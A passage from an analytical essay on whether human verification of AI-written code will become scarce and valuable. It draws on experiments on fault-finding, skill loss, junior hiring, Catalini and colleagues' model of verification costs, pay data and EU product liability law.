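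*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) measured how much having written code helps people find faults in it. The 35 participants were students, academics and professional developers. Each solved one small programming task by hand and another with an AI chatbot, and only read the description of a third. The researchers then planted four faults in each participant's own solutions and five in a ready-made solution to the third task, for example by changing a plus to a minus. They had not told participants beforehand that they would have to search for faults.

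| | Code written by hand | Code written with the chatbot | Code never seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Share of marked places that were not faults | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

People reading unfamiliar code, as reviewers often do, missed a third of the faults, even though they knew the code contained some and each piece was only one function long. People who had used the chatbot kept about three-fifths of the advantage that the code's authors had over people unfamiliar with it. Some of the authors' advantage was memory, since they said they had remembered the original code for 59% of the faults they found. Five participants also said they knew where to look because of their own earlier mistakes.

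The chatbot still saved time overall. It cut average programming time from almost 25 minutes to under 15, and the search for faults took only half a minute longer. The result could differ for a large system, or if the developer returned to the code months later.

The experiment also gives a little evidence on whether experience alone makes people good at checking. With other factors held constant, people who rated their programming ability one point higher on a five-point scale needed 37% less time per fault. Each additional year of professional experience was associated with about 5% *more* time. With only 35 participants, this is poor evidence that experience makes people worse, but it is a reason not to use years in the job to measure checking ability.

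Participants had some idea of how well they understood their code, which counts slightly against Spinellis's worry. Those who rated their understanding higher found faults faster. But 18 of the 33 who gave ratings reported no difference in understanding between code they wrote themselves and code they produced with the chatbot.

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, 2026) reports an experiment in which 86 Python programmers judged AI-written assertions. An assertion is a line that states what must be true at some point in a program, such as "the refund is no larger than the payment". The programmers judged 74% of correct assertions accurately but only 49% of incorrect ones, and they were about equally confident in both cases.

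If an AI wrote 100 assertions and 20 were wrong, programmers with these error rates would accept about 59 of the 80 correct ones and 10 of the 20 wrong ones. The share of wrong assertions would fall only from 20% to about 15%, and the team would lose about 21 correct ones.

Explanations in ordinary language did not help overall, and poor ones made programmers less accurate and more confident. The estimated effect would reduce a 50% chance of a correct judgement to about 37%. In another experiment, *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), fuller explanations raised 34 participants' trust in an AI reviewer, but the experiment did not test whether they could recognise bad advice. An explanation that makes a change feel easy to understand may therefore be a disadvantage if nobody checks the explanation.

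Telling reviewers that AI wrote the code may not make them more thorough either. Khojah and colleagues tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners reviewing human-written code, some of it labelled as AI-written. The practitioners looked at the more complex labelled parts for up to 60% longer, but their eye movements did not suggest more detailed reading. The researchers didn't measure how many faults the practitioners found. In the Microsoft experiment, some engineers left no comments even on code with planted bugs, so Butler and colleagues began to require at least one comment.

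None of these experiments gave professionals a large change written by a current agent, so the miss rates at work could be quite different. For faults that are visible in the code, the best AI reviewers may already do better than a typical person. Claude Opus 5 found 72% of the real bugs in Yang and colleagues' tests, and finding those is much harder than spotting a changed plus sign in one function. The human abilities most likely to remain scarce depend on knowing the system and its users.

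### What people learn when AI writes the code

If people learn to check code partly by writing it, agents could reduce the number of good checkers in the future. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), research done for Anthropic, tested this with 52 programmers learning Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two short tasks, and half of them worked with an AI chat assistant. All of them then took a quiz without AI.

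Programmers who used AI scored 50% on average, and those who worked without it scored 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The gap was widest on debugging questions, which are the closest to the work of verifying code. The programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them themselves. Using the AI assistant did not save a significant amount of time, partly because some people spent many minutes writing questions for it.

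How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal:

| How people used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked about that code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
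| Repeatedly had it find or fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The people who used the assistant to understand the code did about as well as those without AI. But the groups were very small, and the programmers chose their own approach, so the more able or curious ones may have asked better questions. The experiment also covered only about an hour of learning with GPT-4o, a much older model.

Agents that edit the code directly may leave people with even less understanding than chatbots do. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a website for a variant of tic-tac-toe. Some had an agent that edited their files, while others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. The students with the agent finished faster and with better results, but scored much lower on questions about their own code. When everyone had to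 add features without the agent, those who had used it did only slightly better, even though they started from better code.

With the agent, students who knew little about web programming produced code as accurate as that of students who knew a lot, but students' understanding still depended heavily on what they already knew. An employer who looks only at finished work may therefore not be able to tell who could check it.

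The loss can last at least two days. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 85% of the students who worked without AI could correctly recall a line of their code immediately afterwards, compared with 48% of those who had used ChatGPT. The gap in retention was the same two days later. Remembering a line is a narrow test, though, because a reviewer can look at the code again.

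Evidence from longer periods is weaker. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of the contest site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice showed stronger signs of AI use generally improved more slowly, except among those who had qualified for major international contests. People who were already struggling may have turned to AI, so AI may not have caused the slower progress. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why the larger question of how AI affects learning remains open. Controlled studies can measure learning but are small, and records of AI use, which cover huge numbers of people, don't measure it.

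### Fewer young people in software jobs

Beginners also need jobs in which to learn, and Catalini and colleagues warn of a "missing junior loop" if companies stop hiring them. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) examines records up to June 2026 from ADP, a US payroll company, and ranks occupations by how much of the work AI could affect. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, employment of people aged 22–25 fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as it did in the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Companies mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more.

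Software developers follow this pattern. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, which reports that employment of developers aged 22–25 has fallen by nearly 20% since late 2022, while employment of older developers at the same firms grew by 6–12%. So the supply of experienced developers has not begun to shrink, but fewer people may now be gaining the experience to join them later.

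*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) uses a different source, the résumés of 65 million US workers, to compare firms that advertised for people to introduce generative AI with firms that did not. According to the May 2026 version, six quarters after the start of 2023, junior employment at the firms that advertised had fallen by about 9% relative to the others. The main cause was again slower hiring. These figures cover juniors in all occupations, not only software.

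Higher interest rates could explain some of the decline, because they rose sharply in 2022 and 2023 and made expansion more expensive. But the gap in the payroll data kept widening long after rates had peaked. Hosseini and Lichtinger also tested whether unexpected changes in monetary policy affected juniors more at firms that adopted AI, and found no evidence that they did.

Timing is a stronger objection to blaming AI for the whole decline. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) makes this objection in its title, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find some differences that predate generative AI. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* notes that with the fullest set of statistical controls, the declines become significant only in 2024, and that earlier declines probably had other causes. The gap also shrinks when the researchers account for education, and it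 is smaller in national surveys than in the payroll data.

The evidence is particularly uncertain for software. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find a gap after they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, so a slump in the technology industry can't fully explain the gap among young workers in general. But the test leaves out software developers, so it can't separate the effect of AI on them from the effect of a slump. Hosseini and Lichtinger say firms may have cut hiring because they expected AI to do junior work soon. If the firms expected too much of AI, hiring could recover.

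Even a lasting fall in hiring would reduce the number of checkers slowly. If developers work from age 22 to 61 and are spread evenly across those ages, a tenth of them are aged 22–25, so a 20% fall in that group shrinks the profession by only 2%. Ten years later, however, there would be 20% fewer developers aged 32–35, unless people started later or switched from other careers. The fall in hiring therefore cannot explain the review queues of 2026, though it could lead to a shortage of checkers in the 2030s.

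### Whether people could learn to check faster

Having fewer beginners would matter less if each one learned to check code sooner. AI could help by making practice material easier to produce. In ordinary work, a reviewer who approves a faulty change may not hear about it for months, if ever. If an instructor plants the fault, the learner can find out within minutes what they missed and try again on a new example.

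Planting a fault can be as simple as changing a plus to a minus, as Oertel and colleagues did. But learners also need practice with omissions, since AI-written code often leaves out a requirement. An instructor could remove the online shop's rule about packed boxes and see whether learners ask when a buyer may cancel. Practice on the company's own code would teach them about its system, which a general course cannot do.

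There is little evidence yet that such training works. In *AgentForge* (2026), 37 software engineering students practised planning, patching, reviewing and testing with an AI coach. The experiment lasted only one class session, so it cannot show whether the students would catch more faults at work. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that people relied less on AI assistants when they received feedback about their own thinking. That could help beginners learn, but relying less on an assistant doesn't necessarily mean finding more faults.

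Reviewers could also study a change before they see an AI's verdict on it. The research on AI decision aids cited in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* found that this reduced overreliance on the AI but took more effort. A busy reviewer may not keep doing it, and a learner may skip it. In the first pilot for Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

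Automating easy reviews could make learning harder. Houck argues that code review also taught junior engineers how experienced developers think, and notes that Meta's engineers recognise that automated review could weaken this. AI reviewers take over small, low-risk changes first, and these are probably also the best changes for beginners to practise on. A company could keep some of them for training junior engineers, even though an AI reviewer would be faster.

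Better teaching would probably help people acquire general abilities, such as reading code and designing tests, more than it would help them learn a particular system. Woodruff's finding that people who already knew the code did most of the reviews suggests that companies rely heavily on knowledge of particular systems. Good documentation and AI explanations may reduce the months it takes to learn a system, but nobody can learn it from exercises on a different one.

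Some people who can do this work may also not want to. Houck cites earlier research in which developers wanted to spend only about 7% of their time reviewing code. A company could train many more checkers and still have trouble persuading them to check code for most of the week.

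## Whether scarcity will show up in pay and jobs

The argument's last premise, that whatever is both scarce and necessary gains value, needs testing because it doesn't always hold. Few people could take over the work of curl's maintainers, yet many of the companies that rely on that work don't pay for it. The premise may still hold for code review, since employers usually have to pay more to fill jobs that few people want, and most developers would rather write code than review it.

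### When scarce work pays well

A scarce skill tends to pay well when demand for it is rising, newcomers take years to learn it, no cheaper substitute works nearly as well, and employers can tell who is good at it. If one of these conditions fails, pay may hardly rise.

Demand for review has risen, but the firms that Chen and Stratton studied met it largely by moving labour from coding to review. That creates more review work without necessarily raising the pay for it. Cheap AI review also limits pay. A review by the best model that Yang and colleagues tested costs about $3, so an employer has little reason to pay a person $100 to find the same bugs.

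Good reviewers are hard to recognise because a careful review and a careless one both usually end in approval, and they look the same until something fails. Suppose one change in 500 contains a serious fault, and two reviewers each read 600 changes a year. The careful one catches 60% of serious faults and the careless one 20%. On average, the careful reviewer misses about one serious fault every two years, and the careless one about one a year. These numbers are so small that, in slightly more than half of all years, the careless reviewer's record would look no worse than the careful one's, even if every missed fault came to light immediately.

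A manager who can't tell a careful reviewer from a careless one has little reason to pay the careful one more, and may even prefer the careless one, who approves changes faster. Employers could measure reviewing skill better by planting known faults in the review queue. With 50 planted faults a year, the careful reviewer would catch about 30 and the careless one about 10.

### What a check costs in Catalini, Hui and Wu's model

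The paper by Catalini and colleagues contains the fullest economic account of why checking might become scarce. It is a work of theory, and the three economists do not fit its formulas to data. In the simplest version of their model, the cost of having an agent do a task is:

**cost to automate = difficulty of the task / computing power**

A task that costs an agent $20 today will cost $10 once computing power has doubled and $5 once it has doubled again. The cost of checking the result is:

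**cost to verify = w × t / S**

Here *w* is the checker's hourly wage, *S* is the checker's experience, and *t* is the time until errors show. A compiler reveals a misspelled name within seconds, while a poor design may cause no trouble for a year. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can foresee an error that a novice would discover only by waiting. The formula does not include computing power, so the cost of checking stays the same while the cost of automation falls.

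| Checker | Experience (S) | Hourly wage (w) | Cost of the check if t is 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 1 | $50 | $200 |
| Expert | 2 | $100 | $200 |
| Expert after a pay rise | 2 | $125 | $250 |

An expert with twice a novice's experience finishes a check in half the time, so at twice the wage the check costs the same. If experts become so scarce that their pay rises faster than their experience saves time, each check costs more even though it takes less time. Catalini and colleagues call this "verification cost disease".

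But the same formula limits the expert's pay. If the expert's check would cost $250, the company can have the novice do it for $200. Experts can charge more than $100 an hour only for checks that a novice can't do at all, though there are probably many of these. For example, a reviewer who doesn't know when the warehouse packs its boxes won't notice the online shop's refund bug, however long they look.

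Taken literally, the formula also gives strange results when errors are slow to appear. If they take a year, the company would have to pay a novice's full salary for a year to check one change. Catalini and colleagues justify this by treating *t* as the time the checker is responsible for an undetected error. That describes an investor or an insurer better than a code reviewer, who spends an hour on a change and then moves on.

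### When a company skips the check

In the model, a company gives a task to agents when they cost less than a person would. It pays for a check only if the check costs less than a budget, *B*, the most that checking is worth to the company. With a budget of $220, the company would pay for either $200 check but not the $250 one.

A company that can't afford any check on an agent's work can still release it. Catalini and colleagues predict that many companies will, because an agent's output can be profitable on average even if some of it fails. Their term for tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check is the "Runaway Risk Zone", which they expect to grow as computing gets cheaper.

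How much a check is worth to a company depends on who bears the losses when the software fails. Imagine a change with a 5% chance of a fault that would cost the company $2,000 and its customers $10,000. A check that reliably caught the fault would save the company $100 on average, and the company and its customers together $600. If the check costs $200, it is worthwhile for the two combined, but the company would lose money on it and so releases the change unchecked.

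The budget also determines the highest wage the company will pay. Rearranging the formula gives:

**highest hourly wage = B × S / t**

The most the company will pay the expert in the example is $50 an hour if the budget is $100, and $300 an hour if the company has to cover its customers' losses and the budget rises to $600. A shortage of experts does not raise this ceiling. If experts ask for more, they get less work, and more software goes out unchecked. The scarcity premise fails in such cases because the company does not treat checking as necessary, even if its customers want it to.

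The "missing junior loop" could make checks more expensive over time. In the model, people gain experience from hands-on work and deliberate practice, and they gradually lose it again. If nothing else changes, their experience settles at:

**long-run experience = (hands-on work + practice) / rate of loss**

Someone who spends half their time on hands-on work and loses a tenth of their experience each year ends up with an experience level of 0.5 / 0.1, or 5. If agents take over most of that work and the person spends only a tenth of their time on it, the level falls to 1. At the same wage, a check then costs five times as much. Spending the freed 40% of their time on practice would bring the level back to 5.

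The formula leaves out what people learn by checking. That seems too pessimistic, since a reviewer who later finds out what was wrong with a change learns something, though probably less than by writing the code. Including this learning in the model would weaken the junior loop but not remove it.

### The assumption that checking stays human

All of this depends on machines not taking over the checking too. Catalini and colleagues consider AI checkers, whose cost falls with computing power just as the agents' does. But they assume that these checkers share the blind spots of the AI that did the work, so errors build up much faster than under human checking, though they do not estimate how much faster.

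The evidence from code review is less discouraging. The best AI reviewer in Yang and colleagues' tests found most of the bugs that the projects' own review had missed, although repeated AI reviews tended to miss the same bugs. A company that relied on AI review alone would run a real risk, but it would need to measure the size of that risk for each kind of software.

Verification also stays human partly because of how the paper defines it. Once a machine can measure something, such as whether code passes a test, Catalini and colleagues count checking it as execution. They use "verification" only for the checks left to people, and that work could shrink a great deal without contradicting the model.

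Catalini and colleagues expect experts to help make their own skills less scarce, which they call the "codifier's curse". When a senior developer explains in a review why a refund calculation is wrong, that comment can become training data for an AI reviewer. An expert who refuses to supply such data gains little, because another expert with similar knowledge will accept payment for it. Pay for checking could therefore rise for a few years and then fall as experts teach machines the scarce part of their work.

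Catalini and colleagues take wages and checking budgets as given, so their model does not predict how much pay might rise. They note that a fuller version would let scarcity push wages up. Their argument is better at explaining why companies may become unable to afford good checks than at explaining what checkers will earn.

### Pay for checking software

No general pay premium for checking software is visible in the data from 2025 and 2026. The most complete official figures are for the United States, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*:

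| Occupation | Main work | Median pay, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Software developers | Analysing users' needs, designing and building software | $135,980 |
| Information security analysts | Protecting networks and systems | $129,180 |
| Quality assurance analysts and testers | Finding and reporting problems in software | $104,300 |
| Computer programmers | Writing, modifying and testing code | $100,390 |

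Dedicated software testers earn about 23% less than developers, and 39% less at software publishers. The bureau also expects tester jobs to grow by 6% between 2025 and 2035, compared with 10% for developer jobs. Job advertisements have also shifted away from testers, according to Business Today's *AI engineers in, QA testers out* (2025).

Testers' low pay is weak evidence about the value of good judgement, though. Much of their work is running planned checks, which machines do well. Developers do most code review, and the bureau does not separate them by how much or how well they review. It also has no category for formal-methods engineers, who write formal specifications and proofs. Excellent reviewers may already earn more than other developers, but these figures would not show it. The figures also date from the first months of supervised agents.

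Pay can rise quickly when employers compete hard for a skill. Axios' *The dimming job market's bright spot* (2025) cites an analysis by the hiring platform Greenhouse and the pay-data company Pave that found machine-learning engineers' salaries rose by 53% in 15 months, while software engineers' rose by 4%. Nobody has reported a similar rise for people who review code. A direct test would compare the pay in job advertisements that ask for experience in reviewing AI-written code with the pay in similar advertisements that don't.

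### More senior jobs

Job advertisements fit the scarcity argument better than pay does. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the job site's research arm, reports that advertisements for US software developers rose by almost 15% after Claude Code's launch in February 2025, while those for all jobs fell by 7%. Senior roles accounted for 71% of the increase between May 2025 and May 2026. Only 4.5% of software advertisements in early 2026 were for entry-level jobs, the lowest share of any sector the Lab examined.

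Senior developers are the most likely to review agents' work well. But they also design systems, settle disagreements and decide what to build, so a job advertisement for one doesn't show which of these tasks the employer needs more people for. Jobs with AI in the title made up 37% of the increase, and many of them presumably involve building AI products.

Senior roles had an advantage before agents arrived, too. According to Indeed Hiring Lab's *Experience Requirements Have Tightened Amid the Tech Hiring Freeze* (2025), over three-quarters of senior tech job titles fared better than their standard versions between early 2020 and early 2025. The recovery is also partial, since software job advertisements are still 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level. Employers who can choose among many experienced applicants have little need to offer more, and advertised wages for software jobs rose by only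 2.1% in the year to December 2025, according to Indeed Hiring Lab.

Other pay figures look stronger. CIO Dive, citing the pay-data company Payscale, reports that tech workers' pay grew 6.9% in the second quarter of 2026 from a year earlier, faster than in any other sector. Payscale's chief compensation strategist says employers are rewarding experienced people while possibly automating lower-level roles.

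Average pay can rise without anyone getting a raise if the mix of workers changes. A team of five juniors on $80,000 and five seniors on $160,000 earns $120,000 on average. If two juniors leave and nobody replaces them, the average rises 8% to $130,000. A similar change may account for some of the pay growth that Davis reports for computer systems design in *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*. Average weekly pay there rose by 16.7% after late 2022, compared with 7.5% nationally, while employment fell by 5%.

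### What experience is worth

Davis, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, also compared wage growth in 205 occupations. On average, greater exposure to AI made no difference. But it was associated with slightly slower wage growth in occupations where experienced people earn little more than beginners, and slightly faster growth in those where they earn much more.

Davis explains this pattern with an idea from the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson. If AI takes over the routine part of a job, the worker has more time for the expert part, which becomes more valuable, but if AI takes over the expert part, that skill loses value. Writing a standard function is expert work for a beginner but routine for a senior developer, so the same agent can reduce demand for beginners and help senior developers.

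Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026), in *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, found a less favourable pattern. Using data up to June 2026, they compared wages before and after ChatGPT's release, mostly among occupations within the same firm, in industries such as information, finance and professional services. High rather than low occupational exposure to AI was associated with a wage decline of about 7.5% for junior positions and 3.2% for mid-level ones. There was no significant effect for senior positions.

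The two studies use different methods, and Azar and colleagues look at pay for new positions, which reacts faster than the pay of people already employed. Some of their wage data is estimated from job titles and other details. Both studies suggest that experience has protected people's pay. Neither finds a large increase in experienced people's pay, and neither can separate checking from the other work those people do.

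Azar and colleagues also found that workers in the most exposed occupations moved directly to another employer less often, a decline equal to about 29% of the earlier rate. This could hold down reviewers' pay even where their employers badly need them, because a raise often depends on a credible offer from another employer.

Employers can also respond to AI by changing whom they hire instead of what they pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues examined payroll records and found that the adjustment was in employment, not base pay. Employment of experienced workers held steady or grew in occupations where people mainly use AI to support their own work. Because the researchers measured base pay, they would have missed any larger bonuses or share awards for valued reviewers.

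Developers' prospects may depend on how much of their work AI takes over. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) studied earlier kinds of AI, using data through 2023. When AI affected an occupation's tasks more on average, firms employed relatively fewer people in it. When the effect was concentrated in a few tasks, employment held up better, because workers could shift their time to the others.

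Software development fitted the favourable case fairly well while AI mainly wrote code. As AI also takes over testing, documentation and much of review, developers have fewer tasks to move to. Better AI reviewers could therefore reduce demand for developers more than better coding agents did.

### Security work

Security is the kind of checking closest to a visible shortage. *One job that is growing in the AI era* (2026), a New York Times article in The Star, describes recruiters who turn clients away, partly because there are too few qualified candidates. One recruiter says requests have risen five- to sevenfold since the autumn of 2025. The article links the demand to bugs in AI-written code and to Anthropic's Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws.

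Those recruiters mostly look for senior security executives. Advertisements for security jobs in general rose by 11% in a year, which is healthy growth but no stronger than the recovery in software jobs. One security engineer in the same article struggled to find work at first despite more than ten years' experience, but a portfolio of projects built with AI helped.

Security employers also seem to advertise higher pay for AI skills. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity job ads demanding AI skills double in a year* reports that ads asking for these skills offer median pay 14.9% above the median for all security jobs. Some of this difference may be because senior jobs ask for AI skills more often. The higher pay is also for knowing how to use or protect AI systems, which is a different skill from checking code.

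A pay premium for checking might appear first in security, because a successful attack can do enormous damage and budgets for preventing one are therefore large. Skill is also easier to recognise there, since a working attack proves that a flaw exists, although AI can supply such proof too. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that security analysts' jobs would grow by at least 19% between 2024 and 2034, but the forecast may not fully reflect models like Mythos.

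### Demand for someone to answer for the result

A company may need a person to approve changes even if that person finds no more bugs than a machine would. Meta's rule that people must review code covered by financial-reporting law creates this need, as does the senior sign-off that one of Chen and Stratton's interviewees described.

It is unclear how common such rules are. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon would require senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, quotes an internal email about the site's poor availability, but also reports that Amazon denied having such a requirement. The company said only one of the incidents it was reviewing involved AI, and that AI-written code had caused none of them.

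Engineers can also satisfy a sign-off rule without checking carefully. A senior engineer who sets aside two hours a day to approve 40 changes can spend three minutes on each. If the company punishes engineers for approving bad changes, they will want extra pay for the risk or more time to read. If it doesn't, they may approve changes without comment and earn nothing extra for doing so.

More broadly, the law can raise the value of checking. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985 and applies to products, including software and AI, placed on the market after 8 December 2026. DataGuidance's *EU* notes that software developers count as manufacturers, who are liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, people can claim for psychological harm and for property damage of any amount.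 Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* adds that the rules make claims easier to prove and require companies to disclose more evidence.

In the model, liability moves some of the customers' losses onto the company and so raises its budget for checks. If a faulty update to a heating controller bursts a family's pipes, the manufacturer may have to pay for the damage. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a substantial modification may bring even an older product under the new rules, so companies can't avoid liability by updating products frequently.

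This pressure will be weaker for much business software. The directive concerns damage to natural persons, as the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains, so the online shop could not use it to recover the money it lost by refunding orders that had already left the warehouse. Whether the shop could recover that money would depend on its contract with the software supplier. The directive will also take effect unevenly, because each country has to write it into national law. By September 2026, only three had done so and twelve more had drafts, according to Baird (2026).

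Liability without fault gives companies no particular reason to prefer human reviewers. A company can't escape it just by showing that a senior engineer approved the code, because liability depends on whether the product was defective. The company will want whatever prevents the most defects for its money, which may be a proof, an AI reviewer or more testing. It may also want good records of its checks, in case it has to disclose them in court.

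The liability doesn't fall on employed engineers either. A self-employed developer who sells an app may count as its manufacturer, but for most commercial software the manufacturer is a company. Catalini and colleagues expect large profits for businesses that insure or guarantee what AI produces. An insurer might pay well for experts who can tell which companies check their software properly, but it would need far fewer of them than there are reviewers today.

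### What else could be scarce

Higher pay for senior developers would not show that verification is scarce either, because employers may value them for deciding what to build. In the official figures, software developers, who analyse users' needs and design software, earn 35% more than programmers, who mainly write, modify and test code. Differences in education, industry and seniority may explain part of the gap, but even before agents spread, employers seem to have paid more for working out what software should do than for writing or testing it.

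Catalini and colleagues discuss a rival theory by Agrawal and colleagues, in which the scarce factor is human judgement, including the ability to recognise opportunities for improvement. They reply that agents will learn to find opportunities too, while a person who can judge one agent's output lacks the time to judge the output of a hundred. But time limits product decisions just as much, since a manager who can assess one feature proposal in an afternoon can't assess a hundred in the same afternoon.

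Deciding what to build and checking it also overlap. When the online shop's staff realised that they needed a change-of-address button, they were both validating the cancel button and deciding what to build next. If the ability to do both becomes valuable, the gains may go to people who know the business well, some of whom have never reviewed code.

Customers may be scarcer than either. New apps have multiplied much faster than downloads, so the average app maker would gain little from checking code faster. Bhati also lists demand, along with review, among the limits on output. A company short of customers might get more from a salesperson than from another reviewer. Only a company whose customers are waiting for features stuck in review has a strong reason to pay more for checking.

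The cost of running agents could also limit their use. The research firm Gartner forecasts that AI coding could cost more than the average developer's salary by 2028, because agents use more and more computing, which suppliers charge for by usage. Bhati treats the forecast as a planning signal, not an established trend, and it conflicts with Catalini and colleagues' assumption that automation keeps getting cheaper. If Gartner is right, companies will have to choose more carefully which changes to request, and reviewers will have fewer to read.
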